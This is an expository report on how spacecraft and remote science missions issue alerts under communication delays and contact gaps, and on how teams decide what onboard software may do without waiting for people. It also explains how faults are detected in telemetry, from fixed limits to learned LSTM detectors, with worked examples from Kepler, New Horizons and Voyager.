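# Autonomous alerts from spacecraft and remote science missions, and how people supervise them

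## Why distance changes the supervision of alerts

Spacecraft and remote scientific instruments operate unattended most of the time. Software on board monitors the equipment and, on some missions, the scientific data. When it detects a fault or scientific event that a person should look at, it issues a message called an alert. In this report, "operator" means the person responsible for the spacecraft or instrument, who works on the ground unless described as crew.

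An engineer in a power station who receives an alert can usually walk over to the machine. A space probe's operator may receive the alert hours or days after the event, with only the few measurements the spacecraft sent with it, and must then wait again to learn whether a command worked. People therefore have to do much of the supervision in advance, by deciding what the software may do by itself and what it must report.

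### The path of one alert

In April 2016 NASA's Kepler space telescope was about 121 million kilometres from Earth, according to EarthSky (2016). A radio signal crosses that distance in a little under seven minutes. Kepler's operators had no continuous link with it. SpaceNews reported that the spacecraft was operating normally when they contacted it on 4 April.

A spacecraft's sensors produce telemetry, or measurements of its own condition. Fault protection, the onboard software that detects faults and carries out prepared responses, reads those measurements continuously. Within about two days of the contact, Kepler had gone into Emergency Mode, which SpaceRef's *Kepler Spacecraft Enters Emergency Mode* (2016) described as its lowest operational mode and one that uses a lot of fuel. The trigger seems to have been a brief disturbance. According to a later status report on SpaceRef, it set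 off a "barrage of false alarms" that eventually overwhelmed the system. Nobody on Earth knew about this while it was happening.

The team could not learn of the emergency until the next contact window, a period when the spacecraft can communicate with an available antenna. That window came on 7 April, about 36 hours after the emergency began. The mission then declared a spacecraft emergency, which gave it priority on the Deep Space Network, the large antennas that NASA uses to communicate with spacecraft at the Moon and beyond. This priority shortens the wait for the second contact but not the first, because a team can't request it before learning of the fault.

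The team learned of Kepler's problem before it had the data to investigate it. On 10 April the spacecraft reached a stable state with its antenna pointing at Earth, and only then could the team download telemetry and the stored record of events. Power-cycling the onboard computers and subsystems appeared to clear the problem. According to NASA's *Mission Manager Update* (2016), Kepler had used extra fuel and lost two weeks of the first half of its observing campaign.

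The signal's travel time accounted for less than seven minutes of the delay, and waiting for the next contact accounted for 36 hours. If the trouble had started just after the 4 April contact, the wait would have been almost three days.

A command must travel the same distance back to the spacecraft, and the operator then needs proof that it worked. During a scheduled contact on 28 July 2016, the team found Kepler's camera switched off, according to another *Mission Manager Update* from NASA (2016). The engineers commanded it back on, and it began collecting data again at the start of August. They could confirm this only the following week, when a 70-metre dish provided a good enough link, according to NASA's next update.

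### Delay, contact gaps and data limits

Three separate limits shaped these episodes: the signal's travel time, the gaps between contacts and the amount of data a contact can carry. People often speak of them as one limit. *Lagrange Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth Mars Communications Outages* notes that many discussions of crewed Mars missions focus on delay, although the crews face three major challenges with their communication links.

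Signal travel time depends only on distance, so better equipment cannot shorten it. It is usually measured as one-way light time, the time a radio signal takes to travel between the spacecraft and Earth. The figures below for the Moon, Neptune and Voyager 1 come from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day from Earth*. The figure for New Horizons, a probe far beyond Pluto, comes from NASA (2026). For Mars, the lower value applies when the planet is closest to Earth. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the upper value in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* as the maximum for missions departing in 2039.

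| Location | One-way light time | Minimum wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 6 to 44 minutes |
| Neptune | about 4 hours | about 8 hours |
| New Horizons (June 2026) | 8 hours 52 minutes | 17 hours 44 minutes |
| Voyager 1 (November 2026) | 24 hours | 48 hours |

Competition for antennas is one of several causes of contact gaps. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA’s Growing Space Exploration Program* reports that demand at times exceeds supply by up to 40 percent. Spacecraft with people aboard take precedence. Beyond that, the network has no priority list, and mission managers negotiate the schedule months ahead. Over a five-year period, missions received 8,500 to 15,000 fewer hours of antenna time than they requested. New Horizons, Voyager 2 and the orbiter Mars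 Odyssey were among the missions affected. An unexpected alert therefore has to fit into a schedule that managers settled months earlier.

Geometry also interrupts contact. McBrayer and her co-authors modelled a Mars mission with two crew members on the surface and two in orbit. From a landing site at 35° north, the orbiting vehicle was in view for an average of 7 hours 50 minutes at a time, with gaps averaging 16 hours 46 minutes. The signal delay between the two pairs would be negligible, but they could be out of direct contact for most of a day. Relay satellites might fill some of those gaps.

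A longer gap comes about every 26 months during solar conjunction, when the Sun is between Earth and Mars. Charged particles from the Sun disturb the radio signal even when the line of sight just misses the solar disk, so the length of the disruption depends on the radio band and its sensitivity. If communication fails whenever Mars appears within 2° of the Sun, the average outage lasts 11.8 days, and with a limit of 3° it lasts 19.6 days. JPL's *Mars in a Minute* (2024) explains that data that arrive with pieces missing can be sent again later, but a partial command could put a spacecraft in danger. Mission teams therefore stop sending commands during conjunction, so an operator might receive an alert from Mars and have no safe way to respond.

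McBrayer and her co-authors considered placing a relay spacecraft on Earth's orbit, 60° ahead of the planet or 60° behind it, so that a signal could pass around the Sun. The relay would keep the link open through conjunction but add about five minutes to the one-way delay.

The amount of data a spacecraft can return is its transmission rate multiplied by its contact time. A hypothetical mission that sends 100,000 bits per second for eight hours returns 2.88 billion bits, or 360 megabytes, per contact. If its instruments record 10 gigabytes between contacts, only 3.6 percent of the data reaches Earth, and the spacecraft must keep, compress or discard the rest. Distance affects how much data can be returned because a signal weakens as it spreads, not because it takes longer to arrive. According to the Inspector General, Voyager 1 needs five antennas working together to pick up its data and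 will soon need a sixth.

The size of the ground antenna also affects how much operators can learn from a contact. After Kepler's emergency, operators using the smaller dishes could only verify that the spacecraft had not gone back into Safe or Emergency Mode, while the largest returned its health data. So even a contact that happens on schedule may give operators very little information for diagnosing a problem.

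Long gaps in contact make the data limit worse because the spacecraft has to store whatever it cannot send. According to JPL's *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June Due to Sun* (2015), teams made room before the 2015 conjunction by clearing science data from the memories of the Mars orbiters and the Curiosity rover. The older Opportunity rover sent all its conjunction data to orbiters for later replay instead of keeping any on board.

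Voyager 1 currently faces all three limits. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) announced that on 14 November 2026 the team learned the spacecraft had stopped sending science and engineering data. Its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally conveys the data, still arrives. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, the carrier shows that the antenna is pointing at Earth and the transmitter is working, so engineers suspect a separate computer that collects and formats the data. Testing this is slow. The team listens every day but sends commands weekly, so a command may wait longer to be sent than the 48 hours it takes to get a reply. After a similar failure in November 2023, normal science operations did not resume until June 2024. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann,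 2026) relayed NASA's statement of 27 November that the team was still working on a diagnosis.

A remote station on Earth can have contact gaps and data limits without meaningful signal delay, since light covers half the planet's circumference in under a tenth of a second. For example, an unattended seismometer on an ice sheet runs on a battery through the winter and reports through a satellite that passes overhead a few times a day. Its operator may hear of an event hours late and receive a few lines of summary instead of the full recording. Space missions' methods for choosing what to send, and for checking it afterwards, also apply to such a station. But while the satellite is overhead, the operator can query the station and get an immediate reply.

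### Health alerts, science alerts and autonomous actions

A health alert concerns the condition of the spacecraft, and a science alert concerns something its instruments have observed. Kepler's 2016 emergency concerned the spacecraft's health. Its campaign that year searched for microlensing, the brief brightening of a star when another object passes in front of it, and scientists on the ground found about two dozen such events in the data. If software on board had detected and reported these events, those reports would have been science alerts.

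The difference affects how much is lost when an answer comes late. A spacecraft with a fault can often enter safe mode, a minimal, stable state in which it waits for help. A microlensing event fades whether or not anyone has responded. If a second telescope was to observe it, an alert that arrives after the fading has lost most of its value, however accurate it was. Waiting in a protective state can also use up fuel, as it did on Kepler.

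An alert also differs from an autonomous action, which changes the state of the spacecraft without waiting for anyone. In October 2026, for example, the Deep Space Network detected no signal from Voyager 1 at two scheduled attempts 24 hours apart, on the 18th and 19th. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that by the end of the month engineers had worked out that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on, a swap that fault protection makes automatically. They had not yet established what caused the loss of signal. People on Earth first learned of the problem from a missing transmission, which gave them less information than an alert would have.

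Many systems act and report at the same time. People have normally pre-authorised the action for stated conditions, and they learn from the alert that those conditions seem to have arisen.

### Three settings

The three limits combine differently from mission to mission, and it helps to keep three settings apart.

An unattended probe may go months without a full exchange of data. New Horizons began a 321-day hibernation on 7 August 2025. Three instruments kept recording during that time, but operators sent no commands and retrieved no data. Their only regular update was a weekly status beacon. The probe woke in June 2026 on commands the team had stored in its computer in July 2025. If a fault had occurred during hibernation, the onboard software would have responded using instructions that were already months old.

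A remote science mission with regular contact, such as Kepler or a Mars rover, exchanges data with its operators every day or every few days. The operators can ask for more evidence at the next contact and change the software's instructions if it reports too much or too little. Remote observatories on Earth are in the same category.

On a crewed vehicle with delayed ground support, the crew receives an alert at once, but the specialists on the ground do not. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) illustrates the problem with an alarm on the International Space Station. On 14 January 2015, the station's warning system indicated a possible leak of toxic ammonia. Software shut off ventilation, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers on the ground noticed that the expected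 signs of a real leak were missing and traced the alarm to an erroneous indication from a data-handling unit. This first assessment of whether an alert is real, how urgent it is and what evidence is needed next is called triage.

Near Mars, the crew would have to begin triaging alerts alone. Asking the ground a question and getting an answer could take 44 minutes, and during conjunction there might be no answer for two to three weeks. Robotic missions reduce their activity in such periods, but a crew can't because the work of living aboard continues.

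### Correct alerts, false alerts and misses

In all three settings, an alert system can produce four outcomes. A correct alert reports a fault or event that occurred, and a false alert reports one that did not. A miss is a fault or event that the system did not report, and a correct silence is when the system raises no alert and there was nothing to report. The table shows invented counts for software that assesses a spacecraft's health once a day for 1,000 days.

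| | Fault occurred | No fault occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert raised | 16 correct alerts | 24 false alerts | 40 |
| No alert raised | 4 misses | 956 correct silences | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real, which here is 16 out of 40, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of real faults that produce an alert, which here is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Neither measure uses the 956 correct silences, a number that would grow if the software made its judgement every hour. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often faults occur in a given period.

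Some real cases do not fit into a single cell of the table. Kepler was in Emergency Mode when its operators found it, so a message reporting that mode would have been correct, but early evidence suggested that the onboard alarms that triggered it were false. Anyone who counts outcomes first has to decide what would make each alert correct. The table also leaves out time, so an alert that arrives 36 hours late counts the same as one that arrives in seven minutes.

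An operator who receives only the alerts can investigate all 40 and calculate precision, but not recall, because the missed faults are among the 960 days without an alert. If the software had missed 64 faults instead of 4, the operator would have received the same 40 alerts, 16 of them real. Precision would still be 40 percent, but recall would be 20 percent instead of 80.

To tell these two cases apart, someone has to examine data from days without alerts, which a mission short of contact time is least likely to send. Operators discover some misses without this check, when a fault grows until it disables something. Known misses therefore skew towards serious faults, and counting only those gives too low a total. For science alerts the undercount can be permanent, because a brief event that the software missed leaves no trace once the spacecraft overwrites the recording.

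## Which actions can wait for a person

Even a correct alert can't prevent harm that occurs before anyone can respond. Before launch, engineers therefore have to decide, for each fault or event they can foresee, whether the spacecraft could wait for an answer from Earth. They need to estimate how long it would take for the harm to occur or the opportunity to pass, and how long people would take to respond.

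### Comparing time to harm with response time

The full human response time runs from the start of the fault until a command takes effect. It is a sum:

response time = wait for contact + (signal trips × one-way light time) + diagnosis + command preparation

If the first data do not settle the matter, each further exchange adds two signal trips and more time for diagnosis.

A hypothetical probe reports once a week with a beacon tone, a simple radio signal that shows how urgently the probe needs contact. Signals take 9 hours to travel each way, and the team needs 24 hours to diagnose a problem and prepare a command. In the worst case, a fault starts just after a tone, so the next tone leaves 168 hours later. The tone then travels to Earth, a request for data travels to the probe, the data travel back and a command travels out, which takes 36 hours in all. The command therefore arrives 168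 + 36 + 24 = 228 hours, or 9.5 days, after the fault starts, assuming an antenna is free whenever the team needs one. Confirmation that the command worked would take at least another 9 hours to reach Earth.

Waiting for the tone accounts for almost three quarters of the worst-case response time. A daily tone would cut the worst case to 84 hours, whereas halving the diagnosis time would save only 12 hours. For a fault that starts at a random moment, the wait for the tone would average half a week and the full response six days. Designers should still plan for the worst case, because a response that is fast enough on average comes too late for some faults.

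The table applies the calculation to four invented events on this probe.

| Event | Time until harm or loss | Can it wait 228 hours? | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wear in a spare gyroscope | 6 months | Yes | Report it and let people decide |
| Heater failure that would let a fuel line freeze | 3 days | No | Switch to the backup heater |
| Solar panels pointing away from the Sun | 5 hours | No | Enter safe mode |
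| Jet of gas from a passing comet | 20 hours | No | Observe it under a standing permission, or accept the loss |

When people would be too slow to respond, the mission can take a pre-authorised action, enter a safe holding state or accept a loss. Accepting a loss can be sensible. For example, a team may choose to miss the chance to observe a comet's jet rather than let software turn the spacecraft without approval.

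A pre-authorised action needs stated limits. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, a commentary from October 2026, proposes that each permission specify the permitted area or trajectory, the kinds of action allowed, the reserves that software must not use and the decisions that need new approval. A rover that lost track of its position and then recovered it could resume driving along an approved corridor but could not enter terrain that nobody had assessed.

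The limits can be looser for actions the team can reverse, such as switching to a backup heater, than for those it can't, such as spending fuel on a manoeuvre. If software switches heaters because of a false alert, the team can switch back with little loss.

A late command also carries a risk, because onboard software may have changed the probe's configuration since the probe sent the data on which the command is based. In the example, the command arrives 42 hours after the data was sent. The Eurasia Review commentary recommends that, before any new command with serious consequences takes effect, the spacecraft and the ground compare what each has done.

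On a crewed flight near Mars, an alert could take 22 minutes to reach Earth. If a toxic-air alarm left the crew five minutes to protect themselves, they would have to act before Earth received it. Software could stop the ventilation at once, as it did in the space station's 2015 ammonia alarm, and the crew could put on masks and move to a clean section. These steps are reversible if the alarm proves false. Specialists on Earth could help with the slower work of finding the source.

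But the crew could not hold that position for 9.5 days. McTigue, Wu and Vera (2021) warn that on deep-space missions, putting the system in a safe condition and waiting for the ground will not always be enough, or even possible.

### Safe mode and the New Horizons case

A holding state is useful only if it lasts longer than the human response. *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11, 2025), a European standard for uncrewed spacecraft, requires a spacecraft in safe mode to be able to sustain itself for significantly longer than the ground's reaction time, while keeping a permanent link so that operators can recover it. For deep-space missions, the standard recommends that the spacecraft be able to do this for at least the length of the longest solar conjunction plus 10 days. If conjunction blocked contact with a spacecraft at Mars for 19.6 days, the recommended minimum would be about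 30 days.

The standard also covers a spacecraft that cannot reach safe mode, for instance because several things have failed at once. The spacecraft then enters survival mode, which keeps it safe without a permanent link but can make recovery extremely complex.

New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto. The team was loading the flyby commands onto the main computer while it compressed earlier science data. According to the briefing notes in Lakdawalla's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (2015), the two tasks together overloaded the processor. The onboard software switched to the backup computer, stopped science observations and put the spacecraft into safe mode.

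Controllers lost the signal at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to Lakdawalla's *New Horizons enters safe mode 10 days before Pluto flyby* (2015). Since radio signals took 4.5 hours to reach Earth, the backup computer must have begun transmitting at about 10:45 a.m., roughly three hours before controllers saw the first sign of trouble.

Recovery went more slowly because each exchange with the spacecraft took nine hours. Lakdawalla estimated at the time that science might resume after slightly more than a day if the next data matched one of the team's explanations. If they did not, another exchange and another meeting would take most of another day. The engineers understood the problem quickly, but observations did not restart until 7 July, partly because Alan Stern, the mission's principal investigator, gave up the remaining early observations so that the team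 could concentrate on preparing for the flyby. The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, but it needed none of the 30 for its main scientific goals.

NASA concluded that the cause was a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the sequence of commands, not a hardware or software fault on the spacecraft. The protective action was still reasonable, because the main computer really had overloaded and the response did not require a diagnosis. Safe mode can therefore protect against causes that nobody foresaw, but a harmless cause can stop the mission for as long as a dangerous one, until people have worked out which it was.

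A three-day stop during the flyby itself would have made the spacecraft miss most of what it was sent to observe. The team had therefore prepared a different response, called encounter mode. As Lakdawalla reported from the briefing, a computer that failed in encounter mode would restart and return to its planned observations in about seven minutes, without entering safe mode. The team had also scheduled each top-priority observation twice, far enough apart that one restart could not spoil both.

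The same overload called for a long wait on 4 July and a quick restart on 14 July, because a delay would have done more harm on the later date. The European standard is stricter. As written, it allows no planned operation to depend on disabling safe mode, even in critical phases, although each mission can adapt the standard to its needs.

### Levels and functions of automation

The European standard grades a spacecraft's autonomy on two scales, one for carrying out routine operations and one for managing data.

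| Level | What the spacecraft can do |
|---|---|
| E1 | Operate under real-time ground control, with some stored commands for safety |
| E2 | Carry out a schedule of operations that people planned in advance |
| E3 | Adapt its operations to events, using prepared procedures |
| E4 | Replan its operations to meet goals |
| D1 | Store essential data after a failure or a loss of ground contact |
| D2 | Store all mission data, so that it does not depend on the ground being available |

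ECSS sets requirements for fault management but does not give it levels of its own. Onboard functions should deal with a failure at the lowest level that can handle it, for example by retrying a message on a data connection. If that fails, the problem passes to the next level up, with the ground as the highest level. A spacecraft can leave safe mode for normal operations only under ground control.

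The standard also requires each mission to set two response times in hours, one for ordinary phases and one for critical phases, and to design the spacecraft so that it never needs a reaction from the ground sooner. For the hypothetical probe, a response time below 228 hours would be too short, because the team could not always meet it.

A single level of automation can hide large differences within one system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. New Horizons was highly automated in all four when it protected itself, but not when it recovered.

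| Function | Protecting the spacecraft | Recovering from safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Automatic | Automatic measurements, which the spacecraft sent to Earth |
| Analysis | Software detected the overload | Engineers worked out the cause |
| Decision | Software applied rules that people had written earlier | The team chose a recovery plan |
| Action | Software switched computers and stopped science | The spacecraft carried out new commands from Earth |

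Dividing the work this way lets a designer automate one function more than the others. A mission with little contact time might automate analysis heavily, so that each alert includes a likely cause, but still leave the decision to an operator. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. An operator who stops analysing routine faults may be less practised when an unusual one occurs.

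### The case for wider onboard authority

NASA uses the term Earth-independent operations for crewed missions that must handle urgent problems without real-time help from Earth. The International Space Station depends heavily on that help. *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues) describes more than 80 experts on the ground who monitor the station every day and have over 600 years of combined experience with its systems. The station's crew typically cannot see the telemetry these experts watch. On a Mars mission, a small crew and its onboard software would have to do essentially all the monitoring for critical events.

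*From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) reports 33 incidents on the station that needed urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year. Buckland and colleagues put the rate at three to four a year while the station was new. A three-year Mars mission would have about five such incidents at the average rate, or nine to twelve at the early rate. If incidents occurred independently at 1.7 a year, the chance of a three-year mission having none would be e<sup>−5.1</sup>, or 0.6 percent. These estimates for Mars assume that the vehicle would be as reliable as the station, which nobody can yet know.

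The station has also had 660 Class 2 alarms, about 29 a year. These alarms require the crew or the ground to act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage. Dividing 33 by 660 does not give the alarms' precision, because a real alarm can have a familiar cause and a prepared response.

Prepared responses have limits, however. Vera describes the station's procedures as "one failure deep". When failures combine, flight controllers have to look for a common cause, estimate how long they have and consider what could go wrong next. A crew near Mars would have to do this before controllers on Earth could reply.

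In May and June 2012, NASA tested how delay affects such work. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes how crews of four worked in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat with support from a team of flight controllers. The participants were experienced astronauts and controllers. They repeated a two-hour schedule of 12 activities with different one-way delays, mainly to compare 50 seconds with 300 seconds. Some runs were uneventful, while others included equipment failures or a medical emergency.

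The crews first worked with tools like those on the station. They then repeated the runs with text messaging, a shared display of their progress through each procedure, and software that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Of the four functions, this software automated much of the analysis and part of the decision. One crew member reported finishing the recommended procedure before confirmation arrived from the ground.

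With the station-style tools, the crews' average workload rating rose from 3.25 at a 50-second delay to 4.1 at a 300-second delay, on a scale where three or below is satisfactory. It did not rise with the new tools. Both crews and controllers found coordination harder with the longer delay and easier with the new tools. Crews finished about one fewer activity at 300 seconds, but Frank and colleagues tentatively concluded that neither the delay nor the tools made a meaningful difference to how much work the crews completed.

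These results favour giving crews better tools, but they don't show how much automatic diagnosis helped on its own, because the crews received all the new tools at once. The crews also used the new tools only after practising the same scenarios, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. The schedule represented a quiet day, with a communication delay less than a quarter of the maximum for Mars.

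*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025), an exploratory study of a longer delay, found a much larger effect on the ground team. Mission controllers worked with a 20-minute one-way delay during a 21-day simulated mission. In one comparison, their task completion fell from 100 percent in real time to 16.7 percent under delay. This is evidence that support from Earth gets worse with distance, but it does not show that onboard software would do the work well.

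### The case for narrower authority

The station's urgent incidents support wider crew authority more than wider software authority. NASA describes the 33 incidents as unanticipated, urgent and of unknown origin. Engineers cannot write a specific response to a fault nobody anticipated, but they can give a crew the data, diagnostic tools and permission to act. They can also program general protective steps, such as shutting off a failing unit.

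A response that worked in every test may still meet conditions the tests did not include. The overload on New Horizons, more than nine years after launch, was the spacecraft's first fault of that kind. Safe mode worked because the software had to do little more than reach a stable state. A more complex response, such as replanning the week's observations around a failed instrument, depends on many more assumptions about the spacecraft's condition.

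Automatic responses can also cause harm. Buckland and colleagues say that autonomous systems can reduce anomalies but can also make them more frequent or more severe, through poor design or simply by adding complexity. Suppose that a faulty sensor serves both a main computer and its backup. Software that relies on the sensor could treat the main computer as faulty, switch to the backup, receive the same bad reading and keep switching between the two. ECSS requires designers to prevent this kind of loop and bars local software from switching to a unit already suspected of having failed.

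Two correct instructions can also conflict. A fault response might turn the spacecraft towards the Sun just as a stored command starts the engine for a course correction. The standard requires a way to avoid or recover from such conflicts, which may mean suspending the stored schedule during the response.

People therefore need a way to turn automatic functions off. The European ECSS standard requires that the ground be able to disable each one individually, and in normal modes a disabled function must stay off until the ground enables it again. Near Mars, a command from the ground would arrive too late in an emergency, and Vera includes the ability to inhibit autonomy among the capabilities that crews will need on board. Disabling a function by mistake can also be dangerous. For entry into safe mode, the ECSS standard calls for protection against accidental disabling, such as requiring two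 separate commands.

Verifying that a system meets its requirements becomes harder as it is given more authority. Software that responds to 20 independent yes-or-no conditions must handle 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible combinations. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion, even ignoring the order in which they arise. A team can rehearse a fixed schedule on the ground before sending it, but software at level E4 may produce a plan that nobody has reviewed. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, lists verification and validation among the field's open challenges.

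People on Earth also send commands they have not fully tested, so keeping authority with them does not remove this problem. New Horizons stopped because of a flaw in a command sequence its operators had sent, and the onboard response limited the damage.

Whether software should act or wait for a person is easiest to judge one action at a time. Software can reasonably have broad permission to take reversible steps that put the spacecraft into a stable state, because a mistake mainly wastes time. The team needs more evidence that the software will recognise the right conditions before letting it use fuel, discard data or trigger a single-use device. The hardest cases are irreversible actions that cannot be paused, such as the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit around a planet. If a computer fails during the burn, stopping to wait for instructions from Earth may lose the mission. The software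 therefore needs authority to continue, and the team has to test that response by introducing failures at many points in the burn.

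## Detecting faults in spacecraft telemetry

A prepared response can protect a spacecraft only after software has recognised that something is wrong. The software searches telemetry for anomalies, meaning behaviour that departs from what engineers expect, whether or not anything is broken. Each of the two GRACE Follow-On satellites, which measure Earth's gravity, has about 80,000 housekeeping parameters, as Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues report in *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (2025).

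A detector on board can trigger a protective action immediately, while one on the ground has far more computing power but can search only the telemetry that reaches Earth.

### From fixed limits to learned models

The simplest detector raises an alert when a reading leaves a fixed range. Suppose a probe's radio transmitter settles at 40 °C when it is on and 0 °C when it is off, and engineers set limits of −20 °C and 55 °C. The check will detect a heater that sticks on until the transmitter overheats, but it will miss a reading that is within the limits but wrong for the transmitter's current state, such as 40 °C when it is off. A single corrupted reading is a typical cause of false alerts, so software often waits for several out-of-range readings in a row before raising an alert. Fixed limits were still the aerospace industry's most widely used method when Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues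 wrote *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018). They attribute this to the method being widely applicable, easy to understand and light on computing.

Limits can also depend on the spacecraft's activity. Engineers might allow 30 to 46 °C while the transmitter is on and −5 to 10 °C while it is off. If part of the transmitter stays powered after a command to switch off, and the temperature settles at 25 °C, these limits will detect the fault but the fixed ones will not. The method needs a range for every activity and a reliable record of what the spacecraft is doing. Its false alerts tend to come just after a change, when a healthy transmitter is still cooling. Engineers can suspend the check for a while after each switch, but they miss faults that begin in that period. Deep Space 1, a NASA technology probe, used a neural network to adjust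 the limits for 10 temperature sensors.

A rule that combines readings from several sensors can distinguish a failing part from a failing thermometer. If one thermometer jumps to 90 °C while the transmitter's power use and a neighbouring thermometer stay the same, the first thermometer is more likely to be at fault. Controllers made such comparisons by hand during the space station's 2015 ammonia alarm. Writing the rules takes people who know how the parts affect one another, and the work grows quickly with the number of sensors, since 100 sensors form 4,950 pairs. Timing causes many of the false alerts. Power use rises as soon as the transmitter switches on, but temperature rises slowly, so a rule that requires both to rise together will raise a false alert on a working transmitter.

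Engineers can also calculate what a reading should be and compare it with the actual reading. Suppose a transmitter gives off 30 watts of heat, and its mounting carries away 0.75 watts for each degree the transmitter is warmer than its surroundings. If the surroundings are at 0 °C, the transmitter should settle at 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 °C. If the mounting works loose and carries 10 percent less heat, the transmitter settles at 30 ÷ 0.675 = 44.4 °C. This is within the limits for a working transmitter but 4.4 degrees above the prediction, so the comparison can reveal slow deterioration early. The physical model needs accurate equations and up-to-date values, and it produces false alerts when it leaves something out. For example, if sunlight warms the surroundings to 5 °C but the model still assumes 0 °C, a healthy transmitter settles at 45 °C and looks as though its mounting has come loose.

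The table compares three of these methods on the invented transmitter, assuming the physical model includes the time the transmitter takes to cool.

| Situation | Reading | Fixed limits | Limits by activity | Physical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part stays powered after switch-off | 25 °C | Miss | Correct alert | Correct alert |
| Mounting carries 10 percent less heat | 44.4 °C | Miss | Miss | Correct alert |
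| Healthy transmitter, just switched off | 35 °C | Correct silence | False alert | Correct silence |
| Healthy transmitter, warmer surroundings | 45 °C | Correct silence | Correct silence | False alert |

A learned model estimates normal behaviour from past telemetry instead of from equations. It can detect odd sequences or combinations of readings for which nobody wrote a rule. It needs a long record of normal operation, and some types also need past anomalies that people have labelled. It typically raises false alerts on harmless events that were rare or absent in the training data, such as an unusual manoeuvre. According to Hundman and colleagues, NASA tried two such tools on telemetry from the Space Shuttle mission STS-115. The tools found every anomaly the mission's engineers had identified but also flagged many normal events.

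### One learned detector step by step

Hundman and colleagues at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built a detector and tested it on recorded telemetry from the Curiosity rover and SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. They trained a separate neural network for each channel, a stream of readings of one quantity. They used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which carry information forward from earlier readings.

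The network predicts the next reading from the last 250 readings and a simple record of recent commands. The commands help because they often explain a sudden change. The detector then calculates the error as the absolute difference between the predicted and actual readings.

A single large error is weak evidence of a fault, because predictions often fail briefly when a reading jumps for a normal reason. The detector therefore smooths the errors with an average that gives more weight to recent ones. If each new error has a weight of 10 percent and errors have been steady at 0.01, one error of 0.20 raises the smoothed value to only 0.029, while ten in a row raise it to about 0.134.

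The detector next sets a threshold from recent errors, so that a noisy channel gets a higher threshold than a quiet one. In the experiment it processed 70 minutes of telemetry at a time and looked back over 2,100 one-minute values, or 35 hours. It tried a series of candidate thresholds, each equal to the mean of the smoothed errors plus z standard deviations, with z running from 2.5 to 10. It gave each candidate a score:

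score = (relative fall in mean + relative fall in standard deviation) ÷ (n + r<sup>2</sup>)

Here n is the number of errors above the candidate threshold, and r is the number of separate runs they form. The two falls measure how much the mean and standard deviation would shrink without those errors. The detector used the candidate with the highest score, which separates a few extreme errors from the rest. The squared term lowers the score when high errors are scattered. Ten high errors give a denominator of 11 if they form a single run and 110 if they are all isolated. The formula leaves out the consequences of false alerts and missed faults, so a mission would have to account for those separately.

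The method merges detections that lie close together. A final filter, which Hundman and colleagues call pruning, discards detections that barely stand out from the noise. It lists the highest smoothed error in each detection, from largest to smallest, and ends the list with the highest error that stayed below the threshold. In one of their examples, the values are 0.01396, 0.01072 and 0.00994, so the first drop is 23 percent and the second is 7 percent. With a minimum drop of 10 percent, the filter keeps the detection that peaked at 0.01396 and discards the one that peaked at 0.01072.

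The data contained 105 labelled anomalies in 82 channels. The table gives the reported precision and recall, and the counts calculated from them.

| Data | Final filter | Precision | Recall | Anomalies found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | No | 75.8% | 69.4% | 25 of 36 | 8 |
| Curiosity | Yes | 92.6% | 69.4% | 25 of 36 | 2 |
| SMAP | No | 43.0% | 92.8% | 64 of 69 | 85 |
| SMAP | Yes | 85.5% | 85.5% | 59 of 69 | 10 |
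| Both | No | 48.9% | 84.8% | 89 of 105 | 93 |
| Both | Yes | 87.5% | 80.0% | 84 of 105 | 12 |

The filter removed 81 false alerts but also five real anomalies, all on SMAP. Recall was lower throughout for Curiosity. The rover's activities vary more than the satellite's, and some did not appear in the training data, which usually covered only two days.

Hundman and colleagues classed 62 of the 105 anomalies as point anomalies, which well-chosen limits would probably have detected. The other 43 were contextual, meaning that most of their values were normal in themselves but wrong for their time or sequence. With the filter on, the detector found 90.3 percent of the point anomalies and 69.0 percent of the contextual ones. The contextual result is the stronger argument for a learned model, because fixed limits could have found only a few of those anomalies.

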